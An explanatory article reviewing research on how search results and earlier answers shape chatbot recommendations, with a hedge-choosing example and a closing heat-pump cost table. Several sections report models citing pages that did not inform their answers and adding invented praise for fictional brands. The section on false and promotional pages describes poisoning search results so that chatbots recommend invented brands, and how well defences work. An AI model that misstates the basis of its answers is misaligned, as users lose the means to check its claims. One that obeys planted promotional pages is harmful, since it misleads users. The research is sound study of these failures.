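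Ni also tested the same text in different positions within one prompt. On questions the model otherwise almost always got right, a note with a persuasive false argument led to errors 67% of the time when it came before the question and 40% when it came after the options. A note that only named the wrong option caused more errors in the later position. So order can matter within a single prompt, but which position is more harmful depends on what the text contains. Ni tested only one model and moved advice rather than search results, so this doesn't settle whether a search should come before a recommendation.

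Starting a new chat removes the prior answer, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. In Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had 81 wrong answers to trivia questions that it repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and a fresh chat corrected none. These mistakes evidently came from the model's training, not from a wish to agree with its earlier text. (Tran chose them because they had already survived one repeated question, so they were likely to be stubborn.)

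Tran added one retrieved sentence after the mistake. This corrected 67% to 76% of such errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but at most 12% (16% under a different scoring method) when it didn't. For the hedge, a late search that finds "hornbeam is bare in winter" could well correct the recommendation, while a fresh chat without a search would probably recommend hornbeam again.

### Searching for confirmation

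A model's earlier answer can affect which evidence it finds, as well as how it reads that evidence. A chatbot that has recommended hornbeam might search for "hornbeam hedge heavy clay" instead of "evergreen hedge heavy clay". The results would all be about hornbeam, and most would probably praise it.

People have a similar tendency, which psychologists call confirmation bias. CoBiT, a test by Wan and colleagues (2026), uses pairs of scientific claims to measure it in retrieval systems. According to Pagadala and colleagues, the test covers both how a system ranks documents and how it writes the answer. Co-author Lizhen Qu summarises the finding on a Monash University project page, saying that such systems can favour evidence that agrees with a question's framing and retrieve too little that refutes it. For example, someone who asks whether a supplement prevents a disease might get an answer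 that cites the positive trials and misses the negative ones.

One likely cause is that search engines look for text that resembles the query. *FVA-RAG* (2025) points out that a query containing a false premise tends to match documents that share the premise. Many systems then use a second program, called a reranker, to put the most relevant results at the top. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a standard reranker given biased queries put a correct source first only 36.5% of the time. A reranker trained to resist the bias reached 48.3%, still less than half.

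Xiao and Yu tracked the bias through each stage of a search. In their main test, the user named the wrong author, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Three documents supported each of two candidates, and the ones for the right candidate were first-hand records from the time. Six of the nine models with usable results became less accurate. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column gives the results when the researchers kept the user's wrong suggestion but also told the model to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis.

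| Model | Accuracy | Found opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence | Accuracy with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | Not tested |

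The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing documents. Luna included the suggested author's name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user had made no suggestion. The search tool matched words, so those queries returned documents about the wrong author. A search engine that matches meaning might return a better mixture. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but did not open them. GLM-5 and Haiku opened them about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers.

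Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, so this bias isn't inevitable. The suggestion in this test came from the user, so a model might follow it out of deference. The model's own hypothesis had a much smaller effect, which fits that explanation, although the two kinds of suggestion also differed in content.

A search that begins badly can be hard to redirect. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier search steps that led nowhere, then let them continue. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after ten steps through unrelated documents. Seven other models also switched less often, but the drop was much smaller, at 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the earlier work as someone else's rather than the model's own made no detectable difference.

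The order of the search results also mattered. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 points more often when a document supporting it came before one supporting the right answer than when the two were swapped. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one model. This suggests that it helps to read all the evidence before answering, but the search results showed only nine-word snippets, so having to search was not the only difference between the two tests.

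Giving a model all the evidence doesn't always remove the effect. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models received balanced evidence for and against a claim, and tended to stay closer to their initial belief when the supporting evidence came first. Reasoning step by step did little to change their positions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that the wording of health questions affected answers consistently across models and datasets. Models were right most often when the wording favoured the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it favoured the incorrect one.

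The bias also appears when models choose their own tests. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) had eleven models try to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples and getting feedback, and they tended to choose examples that fitted their hypothesis. The task resembles a well-known psychology experiment that starts with the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12, which fits many other rules as well. Trying 1, 2, 3 would be more informative because it could prove the suspicion wrong.

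### Drafting first and checking later

Some systems, including the early methods RARR (2022) and Chain-of-Verification (2023), deliberately answer first and then check the answer. RARR searched for evidence about the claims in a finished draft and edited those that conflicted with the evidence, while keeping as much of the draft as possible. Chain-of-Verification had the model write questions to test its draft, answer them, and use the answers to revise the draft. In one version, the model answered the questions without seeing the draft, so that it couldn't copy its own mistakes.

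Keeping most of the draft makes sense for a biography with one wrong date. It is riskier for a recommendation, because the conclusion may depend on the false claim. An editor could change "because it is evergreen" to "although it loses its leaves in winter" and leave "Plant hornbeam" in place. Every remaining statement about hornbeam would then be true, but the recommendation would still be wrong for a user who wanted an evergreen hedge.

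Later systems handle the draft in different ways. *FVA-RAG* treats it as a hypothesis and searches for evidence against it. Haque and colleagues' system discards a doubtful draft, while PAVE still passes it to its reviser.

Looking for evidence against an answer is sensible, but just telling a model to do it gives mixed results. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the instruction helped four of the five affected models they tried it on. The fifth, MiniMax, opened more opposing documents but became less accurate. Pagadala and colleagues told models to verify their hypothesis, which didn't consistently help and mostly replaced one kind of failure with another.

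Discarding the draft before writing the final answer keeps the model from justifying it, but the draft may already have shaped the search. If the only query was about hornbeam, the retrieved pages will still be mostly about hornbeam. One safeguard is to search with the user's own question as well. In a separate test by Pagadala and colleagues, searching with the original question found 7 to 13 percentage points more of the pages containing the answer than searching with queries written by any of six models.

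## When do retrieved facts mislead the model?

Even when the model searches before recommending anything, the pages it finds can mislead it. For the clay garden, the search might return an article that praises hornbeam without mentioning winter, an accurate page written for someone with different needs, or a page that wrongly calls hornbeam evergreen. The model could recommend hornbeam because of any of these pages, but a different check would catch each mistake.

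### Passages that don't settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, calls a set of passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. If another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the two together are sufficient. By this definition, an article about hornbeam and clay isn't sufficient for someone who wants to hide a road all year.

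Retrieved passages made the models in the study more accurate overall, but also less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that fall is welcome because many of the passages contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. All of these models are now old. Pagadala and colleagues found that a confident prior answer can lower abstention too, by 14.3 points for Gemma with partial evidence.

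Joren and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, without showing it a proposed answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. This check would flag the article about hornbeam and clay as insufficient.

Refusing to answer whenever the check finds the passages insufficient would discard many correct answers. Models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or needed only one detail from the passage. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2% to 10%.

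Training a model to abstain can also lower its accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after such training, and its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The training taught the model to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, but the test also accepted answers from memory, so some of the drop came from this mismatch.

### A category instead of an answer

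A passage can be accurate and relevant but too general. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats. For lovastatin, the expected answer was familial hyperlipidemia, but the page mentioned only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases. The models chose from five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". The table averages results from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

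| What the page named | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease itself | 73.9% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| Only its family | 31.3% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 12.3% | 67.9% |

The three rows cover different drugs and diseases, some harder than others, so the gap of 29 points in abstention between the last two rows exaggerates the effect of the family name. To correct for this, Rayeed and colleagues also asked each question without a page:

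effect of a page = abstention rate with the page − abstention rate without it

Pages that named neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points, while pages that named only the family raised it by 14.7. The models therefore answered 13.8 points more often when the pages named the family, giving 7.7 points more wrong answers and 6.1 points more right ones. This difference was large for two of the models and close to zero for the third, Qwen2.5-7B.

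A cleaner test used 130 questions whose pages did name the disease. The researchers either replaced the disease's name with that of its family or deleted the sentence. Models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentence deleted. Wrong answers rose by only 5.1 points, so the other 12.3 points must have been right answers. The family name evidently helps models narrow down the options, but they don't reliably abstain when they haven't narrowed them enough. The page for the antibiotic moxifloxacin mentioned only pneumonia, while the expected answer was one particular bacterial kind. All five models in the wider study chose some kind of bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining, with probabilities of up to 1.00.

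The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem. When the models could write their own answers, none named the exact disease from a page that gave only the disease's family. Between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the family, which is correct but vague.

Someone can catch this mistake by searching the page for the exact answer. If a page recommends "evergreen shrubs" and the chatbot recommends holly, "holly" should appear in the sources. Telling the model to abstain when a page names only a category works less well. In Rayeed and colleagues' test, that instruction raised abstention by 15.2 points on pages that named only the family. But it also raised abstention by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease, and correct answers on those pages fell by 6.3 points.

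### One fact out of three

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, makes the stronger claim that one true fact can make confident mistakes more common than no facts. The experiment used 160 questions that each take three steps. A similar question about gardening would require finding out which council maintains a road, which hedge it plants there and whether that hedge is evergreen. According to Lathkar, a model given only the council's name may fill in the other two steps from memory and write as if it had looked them up.

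Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions from retrieved passages, and Lathkar added the correct results of none, one, two or all three of the steps. Lathkar had already identified the questions on which a more elaborate search method gave a better answer than ordinary retrieval, and treated Claude's ordinary answers to those questions as unreliable. A program then rated how confident each answer sounded, mainly from its hedging phrases and its use of specific names. The result is an AUC, where a value above 0.5 means that the unreliable answers tended to sound more confident than the others.

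| Facts added | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.613 |
| One | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.595 |
| Three | 0.536 |

These scores don't show that confident mistakes became more common. An AUC compares two groups of questions and doesn't count errors. Lathkar also kept the groups the same, even if an added fact had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is no bigger than the standard error expected with 160 questions, about 0.045. The reported significance levels compare each score with 0.5, not with the other scores.

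The rise didn't appear for questions with two or four steps, or for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku's score peaked at two facts instead of one. Lathkar also predicted that systems which search repeatedly would show the rise after their first search, but GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 0.575 to 0.557. Lathkar reports that the score fell from 0.656 to 0.538 when a model was told how many of the facts it had, but the higher figure comes from Claude and the lower one from GPT-4o.

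That one fact is worse than none is therefore still a hypothesis. Rayeed and colleagues give better evidence that partial information encourages guessing. With all three facts, Claude's score was no longer distinguishable from chance, which fits the finding that models usually abandon a wrong answer when the evidence is complete. To catch a missing step, a user can list every step the answer depends on and look for a passage that supports each one.

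### True facts about a different question

Suppose the search finds a nursery page headed "Our best hedge for heavy clay" that recommends hornbeam. That may be excellent advice for a gardener who doesn't mind bare branches in winter, but the chatbot would be wrong to give it to someone who needs leaves all year.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested search agents for this mistake. They altered benchmark questions slightly so that the answer changed, wrote ten search records that answered each altered question, and mixed these with the ordinary search results. The agents still had to answer the original questions. One of these was how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The right answer was 123, but the added records gave the 2023 number, 108. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for searching, answered 108, while Gemini 3 Flash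 answered correctly.

The table gives the results on xbench, one of the four sets of questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with added records | Gave the answer to the altered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across all three models and four question sets. It rose in only one of the twelve combinations, Gemini on BrowseComp-Plus, where it gained 9.3 points. One question there asked for the main character of a video game, and the added records named the game, so Gemini could use it as a clue.

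Gemini may have resisted better on xbench because it rarely opened the added records. They appeared in its search results for all 100 questions the researchers examined, but it opened one in only two cases, compared with 74 for Tongyi. In one case, Tongyi also gave a wrong answer after finding the right one. Asked to identify a former surgeon from several clues, it correctly identified Casey Means but answered with her brother's name, Calley, which was in the added records.

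The study intended all the records to be true, but some may not have been. People checked 40 of the altered questions and could confirm the answer to only 34. Ten records on one narrow point are also more than an ordinary search would usually return, so the average fall of 5.9 points doesn't estimate how much accuracy agents lose in normal use.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by telling GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The model then gave the answer to the altered question 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%. But its accuracy with the added records rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, still about ten points below its accuracy without them. The instruction seems to have replaced many of the copied answers with other wrong answers.

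The same check may work better if the user does it, because the user knows which conditions matter. The gardener can list them (clay soil, tall enough to hide the road, leaves in January) and compare each with the page. The nursery's page would meet the condition about clay but not the one about leaves in January. For a figure such as the number of new staff, the year is one of the conditions, so this check can also catch an outdated page.

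### When a passage contradicts the model's own knowledge

A model sometimes answers a question correctly on its own but wrongly when given a passage that contradicts the right answer. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 15 systems. They took the questions each system answered correctly without documents, then gave it a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer. They tried two instructions. The first was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken, and the second allowed the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

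In one case, Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. Researchers also tested it with a passage altered to support another video game, "Uncharted". The model kept its answer when the instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge, but switched to "Uncharted" when they gave priority to the documents.

The table shows how often systems switched to the planted answer on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The figures are averages over three versions of each passage, with the changed statement near the beginning, in the middle or near the end.

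| System | Documents first | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Average of seven large models, including these two | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The models trained to search switched most often, perhaps because their training rewards relying on what they find. But each system had its own set of questions, so comparisons between rows are rough. On questions from American medical exams, GPT-5.6 abandoned a correct answer 21.4% of the time with the documents-first instruction and 9.8% with the other instruction.

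The documents-first instruction brought no clear benefit in return. When the passages were unaltered, average accuracy was nearly the same under both instructions in all three groups. In a separate test of two small models, Zhou and colleagues also found no clear sign that the documents-first instruction helped the models use accurate passages to correct more of their mistakes.

These questions are all ones where trusting the passage is a mistake, since the model was right and the passage was wrong. Questions about recent events often work the other way round. A model that prefers its own knowledge might reject an accurate report that a footballer has changed clubs. To see how the choice depends on the question, suppose that a passage is right with probability *r* and the model's memory with probability *k*, that their errors are independent, and that at most one can be right when they disagree.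 The odds that the passage is the one that is right are then

*r* × (1 − *k*) to *k* × (1 − *r*)

A fairly reliable page might have *r* = 0.9. If the question is about a long-established fact and the model's memory is right 95% of the time, the odds in favour of the page are 0.045 to 0.095, so the memory is about twice as likely to be right. If the question is about a recent transfer and the memory is right only 30% of the time, the odds are 0.63 to 0.03, or 21 to 1. These numbers are invented to illustrate why neither instruction suits every question.

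A user can detect a conflict between the retrieved documents and the model's memory by asking the same question in a new session without the documents. If the answers differ, a third source can help determine which is right. A recent, reliable page is more trustworthy than the model's memory for anything that may have changed since training.

Passages can also contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every such contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. Claude also tended to abstain on questions it could have answered. Asking the model to list the points on which its sources disagree would help someone choosing a hedge more than an abstention would, because the disagreement may not affect the choice.

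### False pages and promotional pages

If a retrieved page wrongly calls hornbeam evergreen and the chatbot repeats the claim, the chatbot gives a false reason that it didn't invent. This sourcing error is worth distinguishing from confabulated reasons because the usual checks miss it. Comparing the reply with its source doesn't expose the error, because the two match. Testing whether the passages are sufficient would miss it too, since Joren and colleagues' definition allows them to contain an incorrect answer.

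Telling the model to abstain when the evidence is poor doesn't solve this either. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave small models either passages without the answer or a set that included one altered, misleading passage. The models should have abstained in both cases. According to Rayeed and colleagues' summary, the instruction to abstain worked when the answer was missing but failed when a passage was misleading.

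Some pages are written to mislead. In March 2026, China's state broadcaster reported on companies that planted fake reviews online to get Chinese chatbots to recommend invented brands. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured how vulnerable twelve models are to such content, using saved search results so that nothing false appeared on the live web. For requests for recommendations in 225 cases, from phones to restaurants, they replaced a real brand with an invented one in the top three of ten search results.

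The invented brand appeared in the reply in as few as 13.3% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and as many as 73.8% for the most vulnerable open model. The rate was 40.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is larger than Flash, and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. When the invented brand appeared, it was the top recommendation 57% of the time. For the two most vulnerable models, a single altered page at the top of the results was enough in up to 27% of cases.

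Models were much easier to mislead on topics where they had little settled knowledge. The average rate was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Users probably rely most on retrieved pages for local recommendations like restaurants, and questions about a local nursery or an unusual plant variety may be similar.

Some replies repeated false information from the source and added invented reasons. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a fictional brand and added praise that wasn't in the altered pages, including "drop-tested across multiple impacts". Comparing the replies with the pages would expose the invented drop tests, but not the fictional brand, because the altered pages included it. Luo and Chen also counted phrases suggesting popularity or approval, and found 1.5 to 11 times as many in replies that recommended the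 fictional brand as in those that didn't. The count doesn't separate invented praise from praise copied from the pages, so it can't show how often models invented it.

Plain text can sway a model even when it doesn't describe an invented product. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested how signs of authority, such as a Google DeepMind or MIT affiliation, affected models that reviewed academic papers. These signs reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%.

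None of the four defences that Luo and Chen tried was good enough:

| Defence | Effect on the invented brands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to be wary of unfamiliar brands | Recommended 10.5 points more often on average | Made some models much worse, by up to 44 points |
| Allowing only brands that the model could name without searching | Removed in 95% of cases | Lost 62% to 79% of genuine recommendations |
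| Allowing only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten results | Removed in 90% of cases | Lost 52% to 73% of genuine recommendations |
| Moving pages from more accountable publishers to the top | Recommended about a sixth less often | None reported |

The warning may have backfired because it made the models discuss a brand they would otherwise have ignored. More reasoning had a similar effect in two open models, which recommended the invented brands 9 and 18 points more often with their thinking mode on. The rule that required four results had an easy test because Luo and Chen had altered only three pages, and a campaign that altered four would get past it.

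A user can catch an invented brand by looking for it outside the pages the chatbot used, such as at a well-known shop or in an independent test. A real product with exaggerated reviews would pass that check, so the user also needs to know who published each page and whether they profit from the sale. The nursery is a trustworthy source on whether hornbeam keeps its leaves, but it is less neutral about whether the gardener should buy a hedge.

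## Do an answer's citations show what it was based on?

Knowing who published a page helps the gardener judge an answer only if the page influenced the answer. Chatbots that search usually attach numbered links to their sentences, and readers will naturally assume that each sentence came from the linked page.

Suppose the chatbot now recommends holly "because it is evergreen" and links to the nursery's catalogue, which lists holly as evergreen. The model probably learned this in training and might have written the same sentence without the catalogue. It could then have added the link because the page matched what it had written, and a reader who checked the page would find nothing wrong.

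*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced the claim. For example, when asked for the capital of Germany, one model might read the answer in a retrieved document, while another remembers it and then looks for a document that matches. Both would write "Berlin" and cite the same document, so a reader can't tell from the reply which happened.

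### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

To look for unfaithful citations, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it 1,444 real users' questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, each with five short Wikipedia passages, and the model wrote answers with citations. They then took a cited phrase from an answer, typically about four tokens long, added it to the end of a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

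One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ then cited the Nixon passage as well as the two sources it had cited before.

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | New answer still had the phrase | Of those, cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
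| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in the most favourable of three set-ups. It doesn't measure how many of the model's original citations were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations stayed in place and may well have been faithful. The percentage also leaves out tests where the new answer no longer contained the phrase. When those are included, the phrase attracted a citation in 273 of 702 tests, or 39%.

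The test shows that Command R+ often cites a document just because it contains matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer itself came from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered passage. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead.

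Such switches occurred for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with other web pages. These rates include every test, so the matching figure from the Command R+ study is 39%, not 57%. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained to search, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse.

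They acknowledge that some of the switched citations may have a more innocent explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the claim, so the model may have been following that instruction clumsily.

### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a date or number that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it was given, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

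Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory by this measure. The rate generally rose with size among the Qwen2.5 models, reaching 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, but cited two passages in which the researchers had changed the date to 1866.

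A model can be right to ignore an absurd date, so this test partly measures how believable the false values were. When the false dates were off by only two to five years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.2% to 4.6%.

Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passages even when it could answer without them. It could give the original value without any documents for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of those. When an unaltered page agrees with the model's memory, the answer may not have a single basis, because either source could have been enough.

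Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic programs for checking whether a passage supports a claim were no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. The programs probably missed the changed numbers in the altered passages, which contradicted those answers and which a good checker should have detected. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to the model picking a citation that agrees with what it has written. That can't explain their result, because the altered passages disagreed with the answers, but it does apply to ordinary pages, where even a perfect support check would pass an unused page that agrees with the claim.

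Research on model internals suggests how a model could cite a document it didn't base its answer on. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. Swapping the model's activations between the two runs at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both. The model seems to cite partly because a name in the question also appears in the document.

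Amplifying the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. But the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two overlap.

Documents can also influence an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the right two documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one of the two cited documents had little effect. This is a single example, and some of the removals may have changed only the citations.

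### How often do cited pages support the claims?

Most audits test only whether citations are correct, and some check only whether the source exists. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations from a medical search tool and found no confirmed fabrications, but they didn't check whether the references supported the tool's claims.

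*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

The other audit, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covered news and involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters' journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. That category includes missing and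 misleading attributions, so the figure isn't the share of links that led to pages that failed to support the text.

More recently, in *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited 14 models working as research agents, which search many pages and write long reports. They drew on 130 research questions, although the reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

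Support also fell as the researchers let the models make more tool calls, such as searches:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. The researchers' way of counting claims may explain some of the fall. Their program applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a report that cites less often will seem to have more unsupported claims. An AI judge also counted claims as unsupported whenever it was uncertain.

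Other audits give much higher rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Because the audits use such different methods, no single percentage describes how reliable citations are in general. All these systems also now have newer versions.

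A claim without a supporting citation may still be based on a retrieved source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open research systems, in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of an accurate note. The tracing is approximate because it relied on an automatic judge, which agreed with people on 76% of 50 test sentences.

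### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system can write citations along with the text, or finish the text first and then look for pages that support it. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, because the claim already exists when the system looks for a source. Citing while writing makes a faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee one, as Command R+ shows.

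Adding citations after an answer is written can still produce better support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this approach with citing during writing, using four datasets and mostly Llama 3.1 8B. Two library experts judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations written along with the text. On a fact-checking dataset, the best system that cited while writing scored 94% for the correctness of its citations but included only 27% of the expected ones. The best system that cited afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74%. The systems also differed in other ways, so these gaps can't be attributed to timing alone.

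*C²-Cite* (2026) describes systems that add citations after the text is written by tracing it back through the model's internal activity. These systems look for evidence of what the model used, not just for a page that agrees with the text, so "unfaithful by design" is too strong a description of them.

But detecting what a model used is still difficult. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, none of which read hidden activations. The best ones compared the model's predictions with and without the passages and had an average AUC of about 0.79. But when the researchers used this kind of signal to flag answers from memory, at most 45% of the flags were right. The signal mainly reflected whether the model already knew a fact, not whether it had used that knowledge.

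### Is a supported claim enough?

For a single fact, it doesn't matter whether the model used the cited page, as long as the claim is true and the page supports it. If the gardener wants to know whether holly keeps its leaves, a reliable catalogue is good evidence whether or not the model used it. The page also has to suit the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates this requirement from support in its discussion of health information.

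A recommendation depends on more than the facts it cites. A model that has already chosen holly could cite an accurate page for each of holly's merits and ignore another page that says it grows slowly. Every citation would be correct, but the gardener would see only the evidence in holly's favor.

The difference also matters to someone who wants to know what would change the recommendation. Suppose the gardener learns that the cited catalogue is out of date. A corrected catalogue might lead to a different choice if the model relied on it, but if the model relied on memory, it would probably recommend holly again. The gardener could test this by changing the cited fact in a copy of the page and asking again with that copy. If the recommendation stayed the same, the model might have used its memory or another page, or treated the altered fact as false.

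If a hospital that runs a chatbot withdraws an outdated guideline, it may want to find every answer that depended on the guideline. Searching for citations would turn up some answers that never used the guideline and miss others that were influenced by it but didn't cite it.

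## How should one ask for a recommendation?

A retrieved page can answer a factual question such as "Does holly keep its leaves in winter?" A recommendation also needs a goal, some constraints, and a decision about how to weigh one benefit against another, which retrieval mostly doesn't provide.

Suppose an office is deciding whether to replace its old gas boiler with a heat pump, which uses electricity to bring in heat from the outside air. All the figures about this office are illustrative. Those below assume that it needs 51,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat a year, a boiler turns 85% of the energy in gas into heat, and the heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

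| | New gas boiler | Heat pump |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation | £15,000 | £45,000 |
| Energy used per year | 60,000 kWh of gas | 17,000 kWh of electricity |
| Price per kWh | 7p | 25p |
| Energy cost per year | £4,200 | £4,250 |
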